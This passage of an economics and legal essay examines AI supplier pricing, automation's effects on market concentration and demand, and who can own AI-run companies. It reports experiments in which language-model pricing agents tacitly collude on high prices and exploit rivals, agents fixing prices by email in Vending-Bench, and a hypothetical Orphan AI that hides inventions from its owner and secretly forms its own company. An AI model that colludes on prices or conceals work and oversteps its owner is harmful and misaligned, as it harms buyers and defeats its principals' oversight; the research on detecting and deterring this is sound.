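Athey and Scott Morton treat AI as an import, so the fees also leave the country that uses it. They identify conditions under which displaced workers' real wages fall when cheap AI arrives and fall again when its supplier raises the price, which they call "double harm". They conclude that a country can raise national welfare by regulating both fees and helping displaced workers move into other jobs.

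Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, also start from a single AI supplier, and ask what it should charge if it cares about more than profit. Their starting point is Lerner's rule, under which a profit-maximizing firm sets

(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

where MC is marginal cost and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The supplier's power grows as its human competitors leave. In a simplified version of the model, ε equals the elasticity of demand for the product multiplied by the ratio of all the work done to the work done by AI. Suppose the product's elasticity is 2. When AI does a quarter of the work, ε is 8 and the supplier charges about 14% above its cost. Once the workers have moved to other occupations and AI does everything, ε is 2 and the supplier charges double its cost. A low introductory price for AI is therefore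 weak evidence about later prices, unless rival suppliers have arrived in the meantime.

For a supplier with social aims, Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in Lerner's rule with a number that reflects those aims. The number moves towards zero if the supplier cares about overall efficiency, and at zero it sells AI at cost. The number can rise above one for a while if the supplier is concerned about disrupting jobs, which means charging more than a pure profit-seeker would. Lehr and Restrepo examine 525 US occupations, assuming that AI can do each job for half the cost of a worker. On that assumption, a label would cost $7, and four firms would charge $9.60. In every occupation, the gains from cheaper AI far outweigh the distributional concerns, so a supplier that values both profit and welfare should price closer to cost.

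Lehr and Restrepo add that an AI supplier's market power already protects workers at consumers' expense, because a high price slows the replacement of labour. A tax on AI would raise that price further, hurting consumers while giving workers little extra protection. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the argument against taxing AI would suit an AI company, although it would lose money by following the advice to charge less. The argument against a tax weakens as the number of suppliers grows, and Lehr and Restrepo find that concerns about distribution and stability matter more when AI suppliers compete. With enough suppliers, the fee in the label market would drop towards $1.

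### What happens as more firms adopt AI

In the example so far, all the label firms automate at once. If they instead automate one after another, the first gains a great deal and its customers gain only a little.

| Firms using AI, out of four | Price | Largest firm's share of sales | Average markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | 25% | 1.20 |
| One | $11.00 | 67% | 1.83 |
| Two | $10.00 | 50% | 2.00 |
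| Three | $8.75 | 33% | 1.75 |
| Four | $8.00 | 25% | 1.60 |

When the first firm switches to AI, its daily profit rises from $4,000 to $36,000, while the price falls by only $1, to $11. Its lead shrinks as each of the other three firms switches. If they could never afford to switch, customers would keep paying $11.

Concentration also rises and then falls in a much more detailed model in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper marked as an incomplete draft. Firms in the model differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, so large, productive firms adopt first. When AI gets cheaper or better, these early users expand, which raises concentration, but adoption also becomes worthwhile for some smaller firms, which win back sales. The second effect outweighs the first once enough firms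 have adopted AI. The share of sales going to the top 10% of firms peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Concentration still rises and then falls when firms can improve the AI with their own data, even though large firms have more data.

Firooz and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which about 18% of businesses used AI, and predict that concentration should fall from here. But the margin is thin, because their calibrated model reproduces an adoption rate of only 15.2%, almost exactly where concentration peaks (about 15%). Estimates of adoption also vary widely. In a survey of senior executives in four countries at about the same time, executives at some 70% of firms said their firms actively used AI. The 15% turning point therefore applies only to adoption as the Census Bureau measures it.

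How markups change depends on why firms adopt AI. If AI becomes more productive and therefore cheaper, the marginal costs of the firms using it fall, they keep part of the saving, and the average markup rises steadily. If AI becomes easier to install, so that the fixed cost falls, the average markup first rises and then declines as small firms with low markups adopt it and gain sales. The label table resembles this second case, because the AI costs $1 throughout and only the number of users changes.

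Firooz and colleagues compared the model with data from listed US companies in nearly 90 industries. They matched the companies' accounts with the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills, which they used as a proxy for adoption. In industries where this share grew by one standard deviation more than average, the largest firm's share of sales grew by about 8 percentage points more between 2010 and 2018, but by only 0.1 points more between 2019 and 2025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Markups in such industries grew about 5% more in the first period, though that estimate is less certain, and still grew about 4% more in the second.

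These are correlations, as the draft acknowledges. An industry's leading firms may have grown for other reasons and then used the proceeds to hire AI specialists. A company that subscribes to an AI service may never advertise an AI job. Most of the period also predates agents that can run a shop. The markup measure compares sales with the cost of goods sold, so if a company dismisses production staff and books its AI subscription as overhead, its measured markup can rise even if its prices stay the same.

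The regressions also do not show whether anyone has paid less, since prices can fall while markups rise. Firooz and colleagues do not measure prices, and Gans, Athey and Scott Morton, and Lehr and Restrepo derive their price effects from models. None of this work traces a measured fall in consumer prices to AI. To do so, a researcher would have to compare prices over time at firms that automated with prices at similar firms that did not, holding quality constant. For now, the claim that automated firms make goods cheaper is a well-supported prediction about costs and competition.

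### When buyers use agents too

The number of sellers matters less if buyers don't compare them. Suppose each buyer of labels asks only one of the four firms for a quote, because finding and vetting the others takes too long. Each firm can then charge the monopoly price of $12.50 without losing buyers to the other three. If buyers instead use software that gets quotes from all four every time, the firms have to undercut one another, and the price could fall as far as $5.

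In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to cut transaction costs, which are the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent can collect many quotes at once, read every review and keep looking after a person would have given up. They expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already pay for such help, such as property and recruitment. A family may buy a home once a decade from a seller's agent who does deals every week. An AI agent that draws on millions of transactions could narrow that gap in experience. Buyers may save on the intermediary's fee as well as on the price.

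Easier searching also creates problems. Shahidi and colleagues point to the job market, where applying has become so easy that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years. A label firm that had to answer forty automated requests for every order would need to recover that expense somewhere. Agents also depend on what their users can put into words. A price limit such as "under $8" is easy to specify, but a good translation is much harder to describe, so sellers might cut quality to win on price.

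The companies that supply buyers' agents will want to make money from them, and an agent whose provider takes commission from sellers may not recommend the cheapest offer. Sellers can also use agents, and their agents may learn to coordinate to keep prices high.

### Whether customers can still pay

In the label example, demand stayed the same when the translators lost their wages. That is reasonable for a single small industry, since translators spend very little on product labels. But if firms across the economy replace workers, the people they dismiss are also other firms' customers. The newsletter Unpopular Front quotes the abstract of *The AI Layoff Trap*, a paper by two economists on this problem. In the paper's model, every firm can foresee the problem and automates anyway.

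The model has N identical firms, and each task can be done by a worker paid w or by AI costing c. Automating a task saves s = w − c. A dismissed worker recovers a share η of the lost wage from a new job or benefits, and workers spend a share λ of their income in the industry. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N in sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Without adjustment costs, a firm automates every task if s > ℓ/N.

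With the label figures, w is $6 and c is $1, so a firm saves $5 on each task it automates. Suppose that dismissed workers find no other income and had spent all their wages on the four firms' products. Each automated task then removes $6 of sales, $1.50 of it from the firm that automated. That firm still gains $3.50 overall, so it automates. The other three do the same, and together the four lose $6 of sales for every $5 they save. All four would have been better off if none had automated. But a firm that alone chose not to automate would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would miss out on the $5 saving. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising not to automate does not solve it, because each firm gains by breaking the promise.

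That result depends on strong assumptions. Owners as a group lose only if the industry's sales fall by more than five sixths of the dismissed workers' wages. Cheaper AI raises that threshold because owners save more to offset the lost sales.

The argument also holds under milder assumptions. Suppose only half the wage disappears, so that ℓ is $3, and each further step of automation costs more than the one before. In the model, automating a share α of the tasks adds an integration cost of kα²/2 per task. If k is 5, each of the four firms automates 85% of its tasks, although automating 40% would maximize their combined profit. A tax of $2.25 per automated task would bring the share down to 40%. A universal basic income would not, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits would also leave the decision unchanged, because it shrinks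 the gain and the loss from automating in the same proportion.

The case for taxing automation conflicts with Lehr and Restrepo's advice and with the San Francisco model of Firooz and colleagues, in which a subsidy of about 3% on AI users' revenue gives the best result. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions. Lehr and Restrepo, like Firooz and colleagues, assume that market power keeps the use of AI too low. Firooz and colleagues also assume a single household that receives and spends all wages and profits, so moving income from workers to owners doesn't reduce spending. The layoff model assumes competitive pricing, and in its basic form owners spend nothing in the industry. An economy could have both too little AI use because of market power and lost spending because of layoffs, and then the right tax might be positive, negative or close to zero.

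*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) examines owners' spending in a related model of a local economy, where automation by some firms shrinks the market for the others. Owners' spending changes the size of this effect but does not generally remove it if workers spend at least as large a share of their income locally as owners do. Quick re-employment can remove it if the new jobs are local, since workers who find jobs in another region take their spending there.

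Another reply is that lower prices restore demand. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a blog post answering a similar scenario from Citrini Research, points out that when a software company's revenue falls, its customers' costs fall too, so they can spend the difference on something else. The layoff paper partly acknowledges this, since it counts spending in dollars and so understates how much more each dollar buys. But the savings are spread over all customers, while the lost wages fall on particular workers. A translator who now earns 40% less is worse off unless the things she buys become at least 40% cheaper.

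The effects of replacing labour also depend on how quickly it happens. The blog post argues that half the workforce, in fields such as health care, construction and government, works on quite different timescales from software companies. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) builds the speed of adjustment into a model in which layoffs reduce spending, weaker sales reduce other firms' margins, and those firms automate faster in response. This spiral develops only if AI displaces people faster than new work appears for them, and the model has an explicit threshold between the two outcomes. The danger is greater because high earners account for much of consumer spending and are also the most exposed to AI. The abstract that Unpopular Front quotes also describes "a transitioning economy", which suggests that the problem arises in the years before displaced workers find new work.

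So far the job losses are narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others since late 2022. By August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. The investment firm a16z, which argues against predictions of mass unemployment, notes that the same researchers found entry-level jobs growing where AI assists workers. The economist Anton Korinek replies to such optimism that artificial general intelligence, if it arrives, would not be another Industrial Revolution. Young workers in exposed jobs are too small a group to test a theory about demand in the whole economy.

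Over a longer period, ownership may matter more than the number of jobs. In simulations from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), gains in demand offset most of the exposed workers' losses, but the profits from AI add less to consumption because a small group owns most of the shares. The outcome also depends heavily on whether workers move into skilled jobs or drop out of them, which the model assumes rather than predicts.

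Even households that keep their incomes may not feel much richer. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes reproducible goods cheap while the supply of other assets, such as land, stays fixed. People can use the money they save on cheap goods to bid up the price of the scarce assets. If every household in a city saves $100 a month on services and rents then rise by $100 a month, a tenant has no more money left over than before, and her landlord receives the extra $100.

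## What happens to prices when AI agents set them

When all four label firms automate, competition lowers the price of a label from $12 to $8, assuming each firm takes its rivals' behaviour as given. If the firms' pricing agents instead learn that one price cut provokes another, and stop cutting, the price could settle at $12.50, the price a monopolist would set. Buyers would then pay 50 cents more than before automation, although a label would cost half as much to produce.

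The $12.50 price is supracompetitive, meaning it is higher than the price sellers would reach if they competed in a single round. AI agents have reached such prices in many simulated markets without being told to collude. How often this happens depends on the model, the information it has and the other sellers. There is much less evidence from real markets.

### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two label firms have both automated, so each label costs them $5 to produce. Buyers' software sends every order to the cheaper firm and splits the orders evenly if the prices are equal. If the firms competed for only one day, each would have a reason to undercut the other until the price fell to $5 and neither made a profit.

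Now suppose the two firms compete every day. At $12.50 they sell 7,500 labels a day between them, and each makes a daily profit of $28,125. A firm that cuts its price to $12.49 takes all the orders and makes almost $56,250 that day. But if its rival responds by charging $5 from the next day on, neither firm makes any profit after that.

Whether a firm gains by undercutting depends on how much it values future profit. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, the value to the firm today of a dollar of profit next period. Holding the price forever is worth $28,125/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, that is $281,250, far more than the one-off $56,250 from undercutting. If δ is 0.4, it is only $46,875, so the firm should undercut.

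Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition for two sellers. Each must have

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

where D is the profit from undercutting once, C is each firm's profit at the high price, and N is its profit after competition resumes. In the label example the threshold is 0.5. One impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

Punishment also requires the rival to notice. If it detects a cut with probability ρ, the condition becomes

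δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

The label firms' threshold is then 1/(1 + ρ), which rises from 0.5 when the rival notices every cut to 0.91 when it notices one in ten. Adding sellers also raises the threshold, because each gets a smaller share of the profit at the high price but could still take the whole market by undercutting. If rivals notice every cut, the threshold is 0.75 with four label firms and 0.9 with ten.

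Real firms can easily be that patient. A firm that discounts profits by 10% a year and changes its price daily has a δ of about 0.9997. But equally patient firms could also end up charging $5. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory shows which prices sellers could sustain, but not which one a particular pricing system will reach, so researchers have had to find that out by experiment.

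### From Q-learning to language models

The early experiments used much simpler software. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices, scores how profitable each one is in each situation, and increasingly chooses the highest-scoring one. The sellers could not communicate, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. They also punished undercutting. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Q-learning sellers in the same game and forced one to cut its price. The other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money overall.

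These sellers learned very slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that Calvano's sellers needed about a million price changes to settle, and that German petrol stations change their prices roughly once an hour. At that rate, a million changes would take 114 years. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that Q-learners do not collude if they explore enough alternatives. A review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), describes an experiment in which collusion learned in training broke down when the sellers moved to a different market. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

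Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing firms for 300 periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the design. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with its own earlier notes. The agents could not send messages and did not know how demand responded to price.

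Fish and her co-authors ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not undermine profitability, and the second that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price.

The agents often wrote about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and let the runs continue. This led to higher prices. Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the prompts but weaker collusion. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly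 price. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues tested a more competitive market, in which the goods are identical and buyers always take the cheapest. Each unit costs 0.10 to make, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. The researchers first paired seven conventional learning algorithms in every combination for 10 million periods. Prices ended near marginal cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include an algorithm called UCB. UCB favours options it has tried less often, and when two copies of it competed, the price stayed close to the maximum.

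They then tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two set-ups. In one, the agent posted a new price every period after reading the raw record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices. Two such agents kept prices so high that consumers received only 15% of the available surplus, the gap between what they would have paid and what the goods cost to make. In the other set-up, the agent decided only every 25 or 50 periods. It read a summary of how its own prices had performed and assigned a probability to each possible price. Two of these agents drove prices down towards cost, and consumers received 95% of the surplus.

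The two set-ups differ in several ways, so Bichler and colleagues varied the features separately in a market with differentiated goods. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw record with a summary each roughly halved the price premium. With every change in place, the price was 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers ran each variation just five times, and the results varied widely. The experiment does not show that less frequent updating alone lowers prices.

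The raw record may matter because agents use it to predict how a rival will react. Agents that saw it often wrote about the rival's reaction in their notes, and sometimes turned down a profitable price cut because it might start a price war. They could also exploit a predictable opponent. One agent faced a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after failing to make one. From the third period on, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Equal prices split the sales, so the program kept selling and raising its price, and both prices reached the maximum in period 21.

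Hiding rivals' prices does not always help buyers, though. In one run, an agent with the raw record faced an agent that saw only its own results. The market price still averaged 0.26, well above cost, and the agent with less information earned 71% of the profit by pricing below its rival most of the time.

Firms may want AI pricing even if it never leads to collusion. The agent that updated every 25 periods earned 71–72% of the profit against four of the conventional algorithms, mainly by undercutting them while they were still learning.

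### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, all the sellers run the same software. Keppo and colleagues tested markets where the sellers differ, using a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and ten runs per condition. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two patient agents, meaning agents told to value future profits, settled at $1.80, 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to consider only current profits charged $1.47, and one agent of each type together settled at $1.62, a 10% premium. When both agents were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the premium was 7%. A patient language model and a Q-learning seller never reached stable collusion, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. However, pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left the premium at 21%, because the larger model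 led and the smaller one followed.

The same experiments suggest that extra sellers eventually help buyers, but less than the published percentages imply. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The table uses competitive prices recalculated from their demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Price the agents reached | Premium over $1.47 | Premium over the competitive price for that number |
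|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.47 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | $1.33 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | $1.31 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The three agents reached the price that a monopolist owning all three products would charge. The five agents did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 periods, but even the lowest of their final prices was on average 15% above the competitive level.

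The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four companies in four-seller markets, running each combination 20 times. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from a monopoly price, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents earned slightly less than they would have by competing, but buyers did not benefit. The GPT agents' prices drifted to an average of 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and drove customers away.

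Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit on average, compared with 40% for single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together captured 92%, while markets with one agent from each company captured only 2%. No mixed market differed significantly from its single-model counterparts after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. Buying from different AI companies looks like weak protection against high prices. Differences between agents in patience and data, which Keppo and colleagues tested, may protect better.

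### Whether anyone punishes undercutting

Sellers can keep prices high even if none of them would punish a price cut. To test whether AI agents would punish one, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. This comparison is difficult in a real market, where nobody can see what would have happened without the cut.

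They used the test to study what small language models learn from reinforcement learning, which rewards profitable actions. A model trained against copies of itself learned to add a fixed markup and ignore its rival, and its prices ended near the competitive level. Another model, trained against a program that always copied its last price, learned to charge the monopoly price but not to punish a rival's price cuts. When two copies of this second model competed, both charged high prices, and either could have profited by cutting its price 10%.

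A third model learned to match price cuts by training against a program that repeatedly undercut it. Two copies of this model could keep prices high, with profits about 1.5 times the competitive level, the same as for the model that never punished price cuts. Unlike that model, this one usually matched a 10% cut, but the cut was clearly unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. None of the language models learned on its own to start the harsher price war that would have deterred the program from undercutting it.

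Most models without this extra training didn't punish price cuts either. Among nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested with prompts alone, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did, matching a 10% cut almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Lee found that after the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. A newcomer could often undercut agents like these and keep the extra sales.

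### Warnings, penalties and replacements

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to prevent collusion between AI agents in markets where two sellers choose quantities instead of prices, with 90 runs per condition. A written prohibition on collusion brought no reliable improvement. An outside system that watched the market and imposed penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%.

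Garra found a similar ranking in the DeepSeek experiment, although a warning helped somewhat. On a scale where zero is the competitive price and one is the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.57 with no intervention and 0.24 with a warning that someone was monitoring the market. They scored 0.08 when the simulation deducted expected damages from their profits. The agents did not know the formula for the damages and saw only that high prices earned less. When the experiment added a third seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level, the agents' prices fell below the competitive benchmark. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs.

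Replacing a colluding agent can backfire. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna in which collusion formed in three of five markets. Replacing the agent at one of the two firms usually ended the collusion, but only because the new agent opened with a price higher than the monopoly price. In a second pilot, researchers wiped the sellers' memories, but the sellers read the public record of past trades and kept charging the same price for all ten remaining trading hours.

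### Petrol stations, online shops and airlines

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). Lee reports that Stephanie Assad and co-authors found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) notes that stations with no local competitor saw no increase. If the software had merely helped each station set better prices for its own customers, these stations should have gained too, so the pattern fits softer competition better. However, the stations chose whether to adopt the software, so something else about the adopters might explain part of the increase.

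The American evidence is less direct. Lee cites research that found pricing software widespread on Amazon, and a later study that found price patterns there consistent with tacit collusion, which is coordination without communication. Other work showed that prices can rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. None of this research concerns language models. Keppo and colleagues report that Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but the announcement does not show what happened to fares. They consider such systems too new to have produced much public data.

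Language models in simulations settle quickly enough to matter in practice. Keppo's two patient agents took about 195 rounds on average, or just over eight days if each round lasted an hour, as at the petrol stations.

### A law about agreements

US competition law treats collusion as an agreement between firms. *Learning to Charge More* explains that high prices are generally lawful if firms arrive at them without communicating, and that the same applies to pricing algorithms that don't communicate. The rule makes some sense for people, because a shopkeeper can hardly avoid noticing a competitor's prices. It fits less well when two firms install agents that reliably arrive at the monopoly price, since no manager has agreed to anything, and perhaps none even intended that price.

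All the algorithm cases that had reached US courts when the paper appeared involved an agreement. In the Topkins case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted information sharing between competitors. Keppo and colleagues think their results support that approach, because their agents colluded less when one of them lacked its rival's data. But a ban on sharing private data would not stop agents from reading public prices.

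The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024, has a similar focus. According to the abstract in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024), the bill would prohibit pricing algorithms that can facilitate collusion by using competitors' nonpublic data, and give the authorities a tool for auditing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

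The agents that fixed prices by email in Vending-Bench would be an easier case because they left a written agreement, but a court would still have to decide whether it bound their owners. Agents that match each other's prices without communicating leave only a record of prices. An authority that looks for punishment could miss high prices that don't depend on punishment. It might also pursue the wrong firm. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini agents did most to raise the price but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents, which priced slightly below them. Bichler and colleagues therefore want firms to keep records of the prompts their pricing agents received, what the agents saw and what they recommended.

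### What easy entry would change

Most of these simulations fix the number of sellers, but a profitable automated firm would attract imitators. Suppose anyone can start a label firm with overheads of $5,000 a day. At $12.50 a label, sellers together make a profit of $56,250 a day before overheads. If every newcomer's agent matches that price, 11 firms can share the profit and still cover their overheads, and buyers keep paying $12.50 unless a firm undercuts the others.

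Some experiments suggest that newcomers might not bring prices down. The new agents in *Sticky Collusion* started with high prices. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four language models with raw price records all ended up holding the maximum price. Patel's idea of a successful firm copying itself into a hundred new ones raises the same problem, since the copies would inherit its pricing habits.

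A newcomer can choose different software, however, and often has good reason to. Bichler and colleagues set one of their price-raising language models against a conventional algorithm that could calculate what every price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the language model and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging its high price, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19, nearly three quarters of the way down from the maximum to the competitive range.

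The simulations are therefore most relevant to markets with few sellers, public prices and some barrier to entry, such as petrol stations in a small town or airlines at an airport with no spare landing slots. A lasting monopoly price seems unlikely in a business that anyone can start with a rented model and a payment account. A smaller premium is more plausible, because the price in Keppo's experiment stayed above the competitive level even with five agents, although that experiment also did not allow new sellers to enter.

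## Who can legally own and run a company operated by AI

A label firm may need little more than a rented model and a payment account, but it also needs a legal owner, which the model cannot be. Only legal persons can own property. Human beings and the companies and other legal entities they set up are legal persons, while software is treated as property. If an AI manager earns $1 million for its company, the money therefore belongs to the company and not to the AI. But an AI in charge of a company with no humans in it could use everything the company owned.

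### Directors, members and private agreements

An AI cannot be a director of a corporation in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The state's statute requires a board of directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human. Fagan finds the same limit across American jurisdictions. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, shareholders can abolish the board by unanimous agreement, but they then hold its powers themselves. A shareholder can be another company, but that company has its own shareholders and directors, so ownership and control normally trace back to humans.

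The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible and needs no board. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that settles who runs the company and who receives the profit. State law fills any gaps in the agreement and sets only a few rules that the agreement cannot change. A woman who forms an LLC to sell labels can therefore write into the agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. As long as she is the only member, she can also change the agreement to take that power away from the program.

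### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in a 2014 article on "independently wealthy software" and in later work that an LLC could end up under a program's control. In his scenario, a person forms the LLC, signs an operating agreement that binds it to follow the program, and then withdraws. The company keeps its bank account and contracts, but no member remains to change the agreement.

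The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state laws, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern's argument depends on whether the operating agreement can override that rule. The rule is not among the grounds for dissolution that the Act lists as fixed regardless of the agreement, which Fagan gives as fraud, illegality and oppression. Lawyers often infer from such a list that the legislature meant to exclude whatever it did not mention. On that reading, the agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without members. New York's statute better supports Bayern's argument, because it allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

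The same approach works less well with a partnership. Two people could form one, bind it to a program and leave, but the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more persons, and this one would then have no members.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, treated Bayern's argument as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest helps most. A program could also trade through a company without revealing that it was a program. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to stop this because most countries' company forms would allow it, a company can move to another jurisdiction quickly, and American states do not know who controls the companies they charter. States also compete for incorporation fees, so stricter rules in one state would mostly lead companies to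 incorporate elsewhere.

Fagan calls entities without human managers "likely prohibited" and considers their lawfulness after the 90 days uncertain. A judge would have good reasons to agree. A grace period gives a company time to find a new member when, for example, its only owner dies, and it would be odd to read it as permission to continue indefinitely without one. New York's phrase "other period" also suggests a period that ends. Two LLCs that each own the other would formally avoid the 90-day rule, since both would have a member, but a judge could disregard that arrangement for the same reasons.

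Registries are a weaker safeguard than courts against memberless companies. To form an LLC in Delaware, a founder files little more than the company's name and the address of an agent who accepts legal papers. The operating agreement and the founder's withdrawal stay private, so the registry cannot tell that a company has no members and cannot refuse it for that reason. A court would consider the matter only after a supplier, a bank or a tax office brought a case. Bayern's company would probably fail as a legal shield, but the program might keep trading for a long time before anyone challenged it.

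### When no human remains

Fagan considers what would follow if the law did allow such a company. In his example, a corporation called Parent, Inc. builds a tool, Orphan AI, that searches patent databases for missing links between existing inventions and drafts patents to fill them. Parent also instructs the tool to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several valuable links but hides them from Parent. Without Parent's knowledge, it sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., which uses the links to sell medical diagnostic software.

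According to Fagan, courts can hold Parent strictly liable, meaning without proof that it was careless, even if it could not have foreseen the new company. They could also find that Parent trained or supervised the tool badly. Anyone harmed by the diagnostic software can therefore sue a solvent company, as long as there is a way to trace the software back to Parent.

Ownership is harder to settle because Parent never asked for the second company. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI that another AI creates without instructions. Fagan applies accession, an old doctrine that gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, so the owner of a cow owns her calf and the owner of a field owns its crops. These examples fit poorly because an AI can operate far from its maker and look nothing like it. Fagan thinks the rule for mixed goods fits better.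 If one person's grapes and another's labour produce wine, the wine goes to whoever contributed the more valuable part. Orphan AI did most of the work, but it would not exist without Parent, so Fagan gives Parent the company and its profits.

Ownership is easier to assign in this example than it might be in practice, because everything Orphan, Inc. sells depends on inventions that belong to Parent. If Orphan, Inc. used its profits to build a third company in an unrelated trade, and that company built a fourth, Parent's contribution to the value would shrink at every step. Fagan would still assign ownership of a distant descendant company to the original creator if that creator exists and anyone can trace the connection.

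*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an AI agent may have no identifiable owner, because the owner has died while the agent keeps running or is hiding behind anonymous shell companies. For these cases, Fagan proposes applying first possession, the rule that lets whoever catches a wild animal keep it. If the agent runs on a server that only one person or firm uses, the server's owner would get it. If it runs in a large provider's cloud, it would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody. If the agent is not worth having, the government or a charity would pay a bounty to whoever captures it.

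Fagan's main concern is tax. Suppose two programs offer the same tax-filing service. One has a known owner who pays tax on the profit, while the other has no owner and pays none. The ownerless program can charge less and may gradually take over the market. Cowen described the temptation for an owner to program an AI to do what she wants, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free.

A first-possession rule would reward people for breaking into software, including software whose owner exists but is hard to find, so a court would first need a test of abandonment. If new owners also had to take on the old debts, people would claim only the profitable ownerless firms and leave the ones that had caused the most damage, and the bounties would have to cover those.

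*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to stop orphaned agents from doing business rather than find them owners. Every agent would carry a credential linked to a legal person, and a registry would reject any agent set up to act on its own behalf. An agent that lost its principal would lose its authority when the credential expired, or sooner if it failed to check in. Banks and other counterparties in the scheme would then refuse to deal with it, but it could still trade with those that do not check credentials. The proposal leaves open whether the law should ever recognise such an agent as a person.

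### What Argentina's bill contains

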